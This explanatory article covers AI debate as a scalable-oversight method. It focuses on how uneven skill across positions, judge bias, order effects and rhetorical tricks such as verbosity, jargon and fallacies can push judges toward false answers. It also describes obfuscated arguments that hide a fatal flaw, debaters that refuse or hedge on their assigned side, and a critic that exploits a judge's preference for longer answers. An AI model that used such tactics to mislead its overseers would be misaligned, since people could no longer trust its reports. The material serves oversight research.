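# Unequal Advocacy Skill Across Positions in AI Debate

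## What does debate as an oversight method assume about the two sides?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with human debaters, with language models, and as a way of training models. Descriptions of debate usually say that the two debaters are equally capable, and the method relies heavily on that assumption.

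Debate is meant to address a problem with feedback. Developers shape language models largely by having a person or another model score their answers, then training the models to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, gives the example of an AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments whose reader does not understand the science. A rater in that position can only reward what sounds right, so that is what training produces. Research on this problem is called "scalable oversight", which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human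 judges have limited skill and time.

### How a debate runs

The usual experimental version goes like this:

1. The experimenter gives both debaters the same question, with two possible answers.
2. The experimenter assigns one answer to each debater.
3. The debaters argue over several rounds, often three. In a simultaneous debate both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate the second speaker also sees what the first has just written.
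4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the debater whose answer the judge picked gets the larger reward.

Debaters can receive partial rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran an AI judge eight times on each debate. One debater's reward was its share of the votes, r, and the other's was 1 − r.

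Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a question about where to go on vacation, to which Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other side most. But the outcome depends heavily on the debaters, since Alaska would have won if Bob had not known about expedited passports.

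Step 2 departs from the original proposal, in which the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so that nobody has to lie. In most experiments, researchers assign the answers instead because they want one right answer and one wrong answer in every debate. The drawback is that a debater must argue for its assigned answer even if that answer is wrong.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who must defend an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one rater faces one possibly misleading system with no opponent to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single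 model's answer is in much the same position.

Human judges have mostly been more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues asked people questions about short stories that only the debaters and consultants had read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after consultancies with humans. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions without a hidden text and had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while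 consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and debate sometimes made them less accurate.

Consultancy is an imperfect baseline, though, because its results can depend on how well the model argues for an answer that somebody else chose, even with only one side speaking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not otherwise give. They use open consultancy, in which the model picks its own answer. Consultancy can also look artificially strong if the consultant defends wrong answers badly. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because it lied badly enough for judges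 to notice.

### Where equal capability comes in

The case for debate rests on one claim, which Irving and colleagues made central to their 2018 proposal: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies should expect to lose to one who exposes the lie. The best strategy for both is then to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, so training debaters to win should make them more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others.

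The claim compares the difficulty of two jobs, lying and refuting. That comparison predicts who wins only if the debaters bring about the same skill to their jobs. A brilliant liar can beat a mediocre refuter even where lying is the harder task. Irving and colleagues say as much. Debate relies on agents "approximately matched in strength", they write, because a much stronger Alice may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. (The formal guarantees for debate also start from two debaters who each play their best strategy.)

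Their remedy is self-play, which uses the same network weights for both debaters. Self-play produced superhuman Go programs, and most AI debate experiments now use some form of it. Later work tends to treat the matter as settled. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, for example, Radhakrishnan (2023) aggregates results over self-play only, "so the debaters are always of equal 'strength'". The quotation marks around "strength" are in the original, and the qualification they imply is warranted.

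Two copies of one model have the same vocabulary, knowledge and general reasoning ability. This removes any overall skill gap, in which one debater argues better than the other whichever position it gets. But one copy has to argue yes and the other has to argue no, and sharing weights does not guarantee that they argue both positions equally well. A position-linked skill gap exists when the same model argues one position less well than the opposite one, beyond what the strength of the case explains. Copying the model cannot remove this gap, because both copies are weaker at arguing the same position and only one of them has to argue it.

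Suppose a developer trains a model never to claim that a certain food additive is harmful. An experimenter then sets up a debate between two copies of the model and tells one to argue that the additive is harmful. This copy may hedge, concede points it could have contested, or leave out its best evidence. The training doesn't weaken the other copy's argument that the additive is safe. The judge sees a strong case for safety and a weak case for harm, and votes for "safe". If the additive is harmful, the debate has produced the wrong answer even though the debaters were the same model.

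In the extreme case, a model refuses to argue its assigned side. *InspireDebate* (2025) records an 8-billion-parameter Llama model declining to argue for the motion "We should abandon marriage", and attributes such refusals to safety training. Radhakrishnan also listed refusal to argue for the incorrect answer among the failures to rule out before training. An experimenter can see a refusal and discard the debate, but hedging is harder to spot. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters tuned to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words, so they required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with its assigned side. That rule keeps their positions distinct, but it does not ensure that both argue equally well.

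Debaters that share weights can be unevenly matched in other ways. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both a generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacked the solution. In early runs the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The researchers attributed this to the judge's bias towards long answers, and limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. The critic always benefited from a verdict that the solution was wrong, and in the basic two-turn version it also spoke last. The effects of position, order and the judge's biases are therefore hard to separate, so the result is not clear evidence of a position-linked gap.

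### Five things that can decide a debate

In the food additive example, "safe" could win for at least five reasons, and more than one can apply in the same debate.

- **Truth advantage.** The additive really is safe, and a correct answer is easier to support. This is the extra chance of winning that comes from arguing the correct answer, with skill held equal, and it is the one that debate depends on.
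- **Overall skill gap.** The debater for "safe" is simply better, say a newer model facing an older one. It would probably have done well arguing "harmful" too.
- **Position-linked skill gap.** The model argues "harmful" less well than it argues "safe", for example because of its training.
- **Judge lean.** The judge favoured "safe" before reading a word.
- **Order effect.** The debater for "safe" spoke last, and nobody could answer its final point. In other formats speaking first may help.

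Irving and colleagues worried from the start that no argument might move a judge who already believes the false answer. They cite research on belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether one agrees with the conclusion. This is why Carro and colleagues recorded what their judges believed before the debate and arranged for about half of them to start on the wrong side.

The order effect is the easiest to demonstrate. In a toy experiment in the 2018 paper, two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge, one honestly and one in support of a false label. Both players used the same search method. With four pixels, and a liar who did not have to name the false label in advance, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a significant bias towards the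 second speaker in sequential language debates. Simultaneous rounds remove much of this effect, and experimenters can also show the judge each transcript twice with the order reversed.

Self-play removes the overall skill gap, and careful formatting removes most of the order effect. Truth advantage, position-linked skill and judge lean all depend on which answer is being defended, so using two copies of a model doesn't separate them. If "safe" wins 70% of the time between identical debaters, the cause could be the evidence about the additive, the model's training, the judge's opinions, or some mixture. Anyone reading a result about which side won, or which side people found more persuasive, needs to ask which of these five factors the experimenters controlled.

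### Win rate and Elo rating

A common measure in this literature is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, so 50% means parity. Khan and colleagues noted that a raw win rate can be unfair because some answers are easier to defend than others. To correct for this, they have the debaters swap positions and debate again, then average the two win rates. A debater whose average is above 50% counts as the more persuasive.

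Having debaters swap sides and averaging their win rates is a sensible way to compare two different models, but it assumes, as Khan and colleagues state openly, that debaters perform equally well across all questions. A skill gap between positions violates this assumption, and the average hides the gap. If two copies of a model debate and whichever copy argues "safe" wins 70% of the time, then after they swap sides each copy has won 70% on one side and 30% on the other, for an average of 50%. The copies are equally good debaters overall, but 70% of the verdicts are still "safe".

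An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns many win rates into a single score per debater. The difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A debater is expected to win 50% of matches against an opponent with an equal rating, about 64% with a 100-point lead, and about 76% with a 200-point lead. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they hold only for the group of debaters and the judge that produced them. When Khan and colleagues had three AI judges decide the same matches, each judge produced a different set of ratings.

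A single rating per debater, like the averaged win rate, hides any difference in how well the debater argues each side. Khan and colleagues partly avoid this by also giving each model separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. Carro and colleagues did the same in 2025 for positions that agree or disagree with a model's own prior beliefs. Split ratings can show that a model does better on one side, but not why. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, models earned higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer, which they took as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying. But these models had all been trained with RLHF, and Khan and colleagues note in the same paper that such models tend to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from how the debaters were trained, and a model trained differently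 might not show it.

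## How far can unequal skill move a judge's verdict?

A skilled debater arguing for a falsehood can beat a less skilled one arguing for the truth. How often this happens depends on the skill gap and on how much of an advantage it is to argue for the truth. A simple formula puts both on one scale and shows how large a gap would matter. Experiments give a rough idea of how large the gaps are in practice.

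### A simple model of the verdict

The scale is log-odds. If the correct side wins with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance about 0.85, and a 90% chance about 2.2. The convenience of log-odds is that separate influences on a verdict can simply add up:

log-odds that the correct side wins = truth advantage + skill difference + judge lean

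Each term is positive when it favours the correct side and negative when it favours the wrong one. The skill difference includes both the overall gap and the position-linked gap. An order effect would add a fourth term, but simultaneous rounds should keep it close to zero.

Elo ratings express the same thing in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 100-point lead adds about 0.58 to the log-odds and a 200-point lead adds about 1.15. Khan and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. The same formula applies to these ratings, but the difference between one debater's "correct" rating and the other's "incorrect" rating combines truth advantage and skill.

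Suppose the truth advantage is 0.85. If the debaters are equally skilled and the judge has no lean, the correct side wins 70% of the time. If the debater on the correct side is instead 200 Elo points weaker, the sum is 0.85 − 1.15 = −0.30, and judge accuracy drops to about 43%, which is worse than chance. A majority vote among several such judges would be even less accurate if they erred independently.

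If the stronger debater gets the correct side instead, accuracy rises to 88%. Assigning sides at random would therefore give an average accuracy of about 65%, only five points below the result for equal debaters. The drop in the average is small because the gains when the stronger debater has the correct side offset most of the losses when it has the wrong one.

Gaps of 200 points occur between different models. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo a rating of −60, when each wrote 16 versions of every argument and another model picked the most persuasive. In a direct match between slightly different versions of these two debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18% of debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, 25% of those judged by Claude 2.1, and 30% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. These win rates average over both assignments of sides.

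The truth advantage varies a lot between experiments, but 0.85 seems to be in the right region. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.0. A 200-point handicap for the correct side would reduce that to about 70%. The result that Carro and colleagues measured in 2026 is closer to 0.85. Their human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is a change in log-odds from −0.35 to 0.31, or roughly 0.66 in the truth's favour. This estimate is crude, since it averages over judges with different starting beliefs and may include some position-linked skill.

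A judge's initial lean adds to the sum in the same way. A judge who favours the wrong answer by 1.15 before reading anything will also be right 43% of the time, even if the debaters are equally skilled.

The formula is a simplification because it treats the terms as independent. A judge who cannot follow the arguments might ignore differences in skill, and the truth advantage might depend on how good the debaters are. Other researchers have nonetheless found the Elo form useful for oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rates judges and debaters as opponents in a game where the debaters try to defeat the judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were not harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the two debaters work against each other.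 They also list as a limitation that models may argue some perspectives better than others, regardless of which are true, but they do not analyze that problem.

### When skill follows the model's beliefs

A 200-point gap between two different models is easy to avoid by using two copies of one model. A gap is harder to avoid when a model argues better for positions it already believes, as Carro and colleagues reported in 2025. The effect on accuracy depends on how often those beliefs are right.

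Suppose the truth advantage is still 0.85 and the model argues better for the answer it believes by 0.6 in log-odds, or about 104 Elo points. These numbers are again illustrative. The skill gap adds to the truth advantage when the model believes the correct answer, giving 1.45, and subtracts from it when the model believes the wrong one, leaving 0.25.

| Questions | Judge accuracy with no gap | Judge accuracy with a gap of 0.6 |
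|---|---|---|
| Model believes the correct answer | 70% | 81% |
| Model believes the wrong answer | 70% | 56% |
| All questions, if the model is right on 90% | 70% | 79% |
| All questions, if the model is right on 30% | 70% | 64% |

If the model is right on 90% of questions, the skill gap raises the judge's overall accuracy from 70% to about 79%. On the questions the model gets wrong, however, accuracy falls to 56%, which is not much better than guessing. An experimenter who reports only overall accuracy would conclude that debate is working better than before.

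In 1,000 debates with no skill gap, the judge makes about 299 errors, 30 of them on questions that the model also gets wrong. With the gap, the total falls to about 215, but the number on those questions rises to 44, so their share of all errors goes from 10% to 20%.

When a model argues more skillfully for the side it believes, the judge is less likely to discover that the belief is wrong. Oversight is most needed in these cases, because when the model's belief is correct, a developer could have got the right answer by asking it.

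A larger skill gap widens the difference between overall accuracy and accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. With a gap of 1.15 and the model still right on 90% of questions, overall accuracy rises to about 84%, while accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong falls to 43%. A gap of 0.6 lowers overall accuracy only when the model is right on fewer than about 56% of questions. Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers, and a capable model may know most of those answers too. Such a test would show the gap raising accuracy, while the harm would appear on questions at the edge of what the model knows, for which nobody has an answer key.

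Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the incorrect answer. They point out that in the limiting case, where a debater always concedes on the wrong side, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the method would be useless on questions where the model doesn't know the answer and there are no labels. They chose the most plausible wrong answer to each question partly to reduce concessions, and recommended tuning debaters for Elo rating instead of judge accuracy for the same reason.

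### What rhetorical tricks do to human judges

The numbers so far describe the effect of a hypothetical skill gap, but a recent experiment created one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took debates written by language models, improved one side's rhetoric without changing its case, and measured how human verdicts moved. This is direct evidence about debate, although the skill gap came from the researchers' instructions rather than the model's own tendencies.

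The debates concerned four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found suspicious. Each side gave three speeches, which set the scene, made the accusation and rebutted the opponent. The debaters had to stick to facts from the story. The judges saw only the debate.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

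- anchoring, where the debater keeps steering the argument back to the facts it presented at the start
- verbosity, where the debater uses many more words and adds one more supporting reason
- fallacies, where the debater relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones
- jargon, where the debater uses legal or technical language that adds nothing to the argument

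They applied each intervention to the culprit's accuser in some versions and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, with two variants of each. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates. They analysed verdicts from 369 people, each of whom judged a single debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. Of these, 297 saw a manipulated debate and 72 saw an unaltered one.

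Judges picked the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker had the manipulated speeches, and 49.7% when the second speaker had them. The average effect is half that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is about 0.37 in log-odds, or about 64 Elo points.

The separate interventions had estimated effects of 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 72 to 76 judges for each, and there was no evidence that the four effects differed. So the experiment supports the claim that this kind of rhetoric moves verdicts, but not a claim about any particular trick.

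The figure of 8.6 points may be high for these tricks, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates with six language models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The human judges therefore saw only rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Second, they reused the other side's speeches from the unaltered debate, so the opponent had no chance to point out a false choice or a weak argument hidden behind jargon.

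However, the interventions came from fixed instructions. A debater trained over many rounds to win might find rhetoric that works better than anything in the researchers' rubric. Liu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges picked the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had the manipulated speeches. Taken at face value, the manipulation helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. This may well be noise, since the unaltered debates had only 72 judges, but it means that the evidence comes from the contrast between the two manipulated conditions.

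Judges of the unaltered debates were right about 51% of the time, so the truth advantage in this experiment was also close to zero. The experiment therefore didn't test how well the same rhetorical tricks would work against a strong correct case. If the additive formula holds, a push of 0.37 against the truth would lower accuracy from 70% to about 62%, or from 88% to about 84%.

Judges favored the first speaker, by about 0.45 in log-odds, more strongly than they favored the manipulated side. Accuracy was 63% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when they spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story, so this comparison sets two stories against two others, and some of the 22-point difference could come from the stories themselves.

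People mostly did not notice the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% correctly identified the type of manipulation.

The people who correctly named the biased side had voted for it less often, 48% of the time against 63% for everyone else. This gap doesn't show that noticing a trick protects a judge from it, because Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict. People who had voted against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. Those who named the biased side correctly were also about as accurate as the rest, with 52% finding the culprit compared with 51%. Prior familiarity with the type of bias made no difference to how often judges followed it.

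### Why better debaters can still help

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made debate better, even if skilled rhetoric can mislead judges. They also found that most wrong verdicts came from weak advocacy for the truth. Their debaters, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are long out of date, so the exact figures are only of historical interest, but the reason both findings can hold has not changed.

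For the error analysis, Khan and colleagues went back over every case in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer, 161 out of 953 judgements. They read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then recorded what had gone wrong, sometimes giving several causes for one case. Among the wrong verdicts in debates:

- 67% involved poor use of evidence by the debater on the correct side
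- 26% involved that debater failing to answer the opponent's arguments properly
- 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations
- 25% involved an inattentive judge
- 5% involved a judge relying on mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs

Often the debater arguing for the correct answer never quoted a passage in the story that would have proved it or refuted the opponent. In terms of the formula, wrong verdicts came mostly from the correct side's poor performance, with judge lean contributing little.

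Both debaters were copies of the same model, so an overall skill gap cannot be the cause. Some of it was probably luck, with the same model finding the decisive passage in one debate and missing it in the next. The analysis also covers only debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Correct debaters may have chosen equally poor quotations in many debates they won, so we cannot infer from the 67% how many verdicts better quotations would have changed.

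The finding about persuasiveness came from a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill by having a debater write several versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive, or by having another model criticise a draft before the debater revised it. After rating the debaters, they had each one argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating.

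Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo or a modestly optimised Claude 2.1 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' Elo ratings were 139 points apart. The ratings came from AI judges, and people were evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

These findings are consistent if we separate the general level of skill from the difference in skill between the debaters. When two copies of a model debate, making the model more persuasive improves both sides, so the difference in skill need not change. The truth advantage can still grow, because a better debater is more likely to find a decisive passage if one exists, and such a passage exists more often for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues' ratings are consistent with this explanation, since stronger debaters had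 a larger lead when arguing for the correct answer than weaker ones did.

The error analysis concerns individual debates in which the debater for the correct answer argued less well than it could have. Improving both debaters would make some of these failures rarer, but improving only the debater for the wrong answer would make them more damaging. In the illustrative numbers, if improving both debaters raises the truth advantage from 0.85 to 1.15, accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. If only the debater for the wrong answer improves, by the same 200 points, accuracy falls to 43%.

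Consultancy is an example of skilled advocacy without an opponent. As Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had left the models more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers.

The benefit of better debaters also depended on evidence that the judge could check. Debaters could quote the story, and an automatic tool marked whether each quotation was genuine. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, AI judges became less accurate. A debater with a false answer could then invent details more easily. It is unclear how far the result extends to settings where no text is hidden from the judge. Later work has turned to other kinds of task, such as Elasky and colleagues' code and abstract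 puzzles, where the judge can see the whole problem.

### What debating skill can consist of

An Elo rating measures how much skill a debater has, but not what that skill consists of. One of the clearest answers to that second question comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts in text conversations about UK policy. Each persuader tried to shift one person's opinion with no opponent arguing back, so the study is evidence about persuasion rather than debate.

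The experts included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of these debaters in two four-hour sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

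The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the speed and message length of the debaters in the original study. Those debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

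So a large part of the AI's advantage seems to have been volume. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, but the experiment with the limits also suggests that volume mattered. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

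Debate designers can remove some of this advantage by giving both sides the same word limit. Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words after finding that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote longer arguments. An opponent can also challenge false claims, which nobody did in the persuasion study, but answering a long list of claims leaves fewer words for the opponent's own case.

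A word limit does less to reduce a skill gap that depends on the assigned position, because a copy of the model that hedges will still make fewer claims in the same 150 words. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related worry that, in political persuasion, AI companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had access to the same systems.

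## Do the mathematical guarantees for debate hold when skill is unequal?

The case for debate also rests on mathematical proofs, which theorists have been extending since the original 2018 proposal. The proofs show that, under particular rules, honesty wins if both debaters are ideal, meaning that they play their best strategies. A trained model that argues some positions less skillfully than others falls short of its best strategy on those positions, so the question is how much of each guarantee still holds.

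In the basic form shared by these protocols, one debater, usually called Alice, makes a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to expose it if it is false. The proofs establish completeness, which means that Alice can win if her claim is true, and soundness, which means that Bob can stop her from benefiting if it is false.

Each half of the guarantee depends on the skill of the player on the correct side. Suppose Alice claims that the food additive is safe, and Bob, a copy of the same model, argues badly for "harmful". If the additive is safe, Bob's weakness doesn't matter, because he should lose anyway. If it is harmful, soundness no longer applies, because it requires a capable Bob. Once that condition fails, the proof implies nothing about how often the truth wins, whereas the log-odds model predicts that accuracy falls gradually as the skill gap grows.

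### Perfect play in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only modest computation. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an extremely long time.

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below some large number:

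1. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half.
2. Bob names the half that she has miscounted.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat until only one number is left.
4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob always has a correct choice. But he has to know which half is wrong, which may require counting the primes himself. His errors also compound over the 20 halvings needed for numbers up to about a million. If he has a 95% chance of picking the miscounted half each time, he gets all 20 choices right in only about 36% of debates.

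Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that nearly optimal debaters would still try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also described how a skill gap might develop during training. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. A debater that went back to lying would then win.

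### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that debate can fail even if the debaters are equally skilled and try equally hard. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the faulty step.

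Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number chosen to be hard to factor. A quick test shows it is not prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. They doubted that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

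The strategy is fairly general. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They support that subclaim with another chosen the same way, and repeat. Eventually they are either defending something true or have assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem from a position-linked skill gap, because even a debater with no reluctance to argue its position would be unable to answer them. They reduce the truth advantage itself by making a lie easy to construct and very hard to refute. Theorists designed the later protocols largely to get around this problem, and those protocols require different skills from each debater.

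### Limiting the work of the honest side

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument. In the simplest version, the other debater, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player can win with a feasible amount of computation even if the opponent's is unlimited. An overall skill gap in the liar's favour therefore does no harm, which is a large improvement on the original proposal.

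The guarantees mainly require that a person with enough time could check the full argument, and that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If the other debater, Bob, objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

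The proof's standard for "close enough" is strict. Even if the process does not amplify errors in individual judgements, the margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A model that misjudges how people see one side of an issue could easily miss by more than that, although constants in proofs of this kind are often far stricter than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the accuracy requirement could be relaxed.

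A position-linked gap can break this guarantee by keeping Bob silent. Once the models are in use, the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If Alice wrongly concludes that the additive is safe and Bob is reluctant to say that a safety study is flawed, the developer accepts the false conclusion. Soundness holds whatever Alice does, but only if Bob finds the bad step and objects to it. Completeness likewise requires Alice to write out the full case for a true answer, even if she has learned to avoid that answer.

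### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Writing out every step is expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to debates that follow a single branch of an argument, but gave Bob a different job:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
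3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until human judgement settles the last one.

Alice earns more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she gets its direction right. Suppose she offers an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each step a 1% chance of being false. Alice cannot name a step where he is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing. Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where the flaw is, whereas in earlier recursive debates he had to find it.

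In exchange, Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. A proof that collapses if any one of its 100 steps fails is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

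Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim her argument depends on. If she can, and the argument is stable, she can secure a positive expected reward against any Bob. Bob's guarantee is weaker. For each strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can limit what she gains by lying, but that Bob may fail against a different strategy. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's, so that he keeps up with her current strategy.

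Since Bob no longer argues for a position, this design should remove some position-linked gaps, but it may not remove all of them. A model reluctant to argue "harmful" may also assign too much probability to subclaims that support "safe". An honest Alice could gain by pointing this out, but if she is a copy of the same model, she may have the same bias, and then neither player corrects it.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the equilibrium version of the theorem, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error term. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% correctly. If the model argues badly for the correct answer on 4% of questions, Alice could get all of those wrong without violating the theorem.

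### Best play that does not depend on the opponent

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed both the averaging and the dependence on Alice's strategy. Their protocol uses fractional block sensitivity (ρ), which measures how easily a few well-hidden errors could overturn a conclusion. This measure is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

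Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A person checks the last subclaim.

For example, Alice might claim that two thirds of published papers support some statistical assumption, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it must then be misreported, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one of them at random. This corresponds to ρ = 4. If she instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single error would change the result, and she loses because her argument is so fragile.

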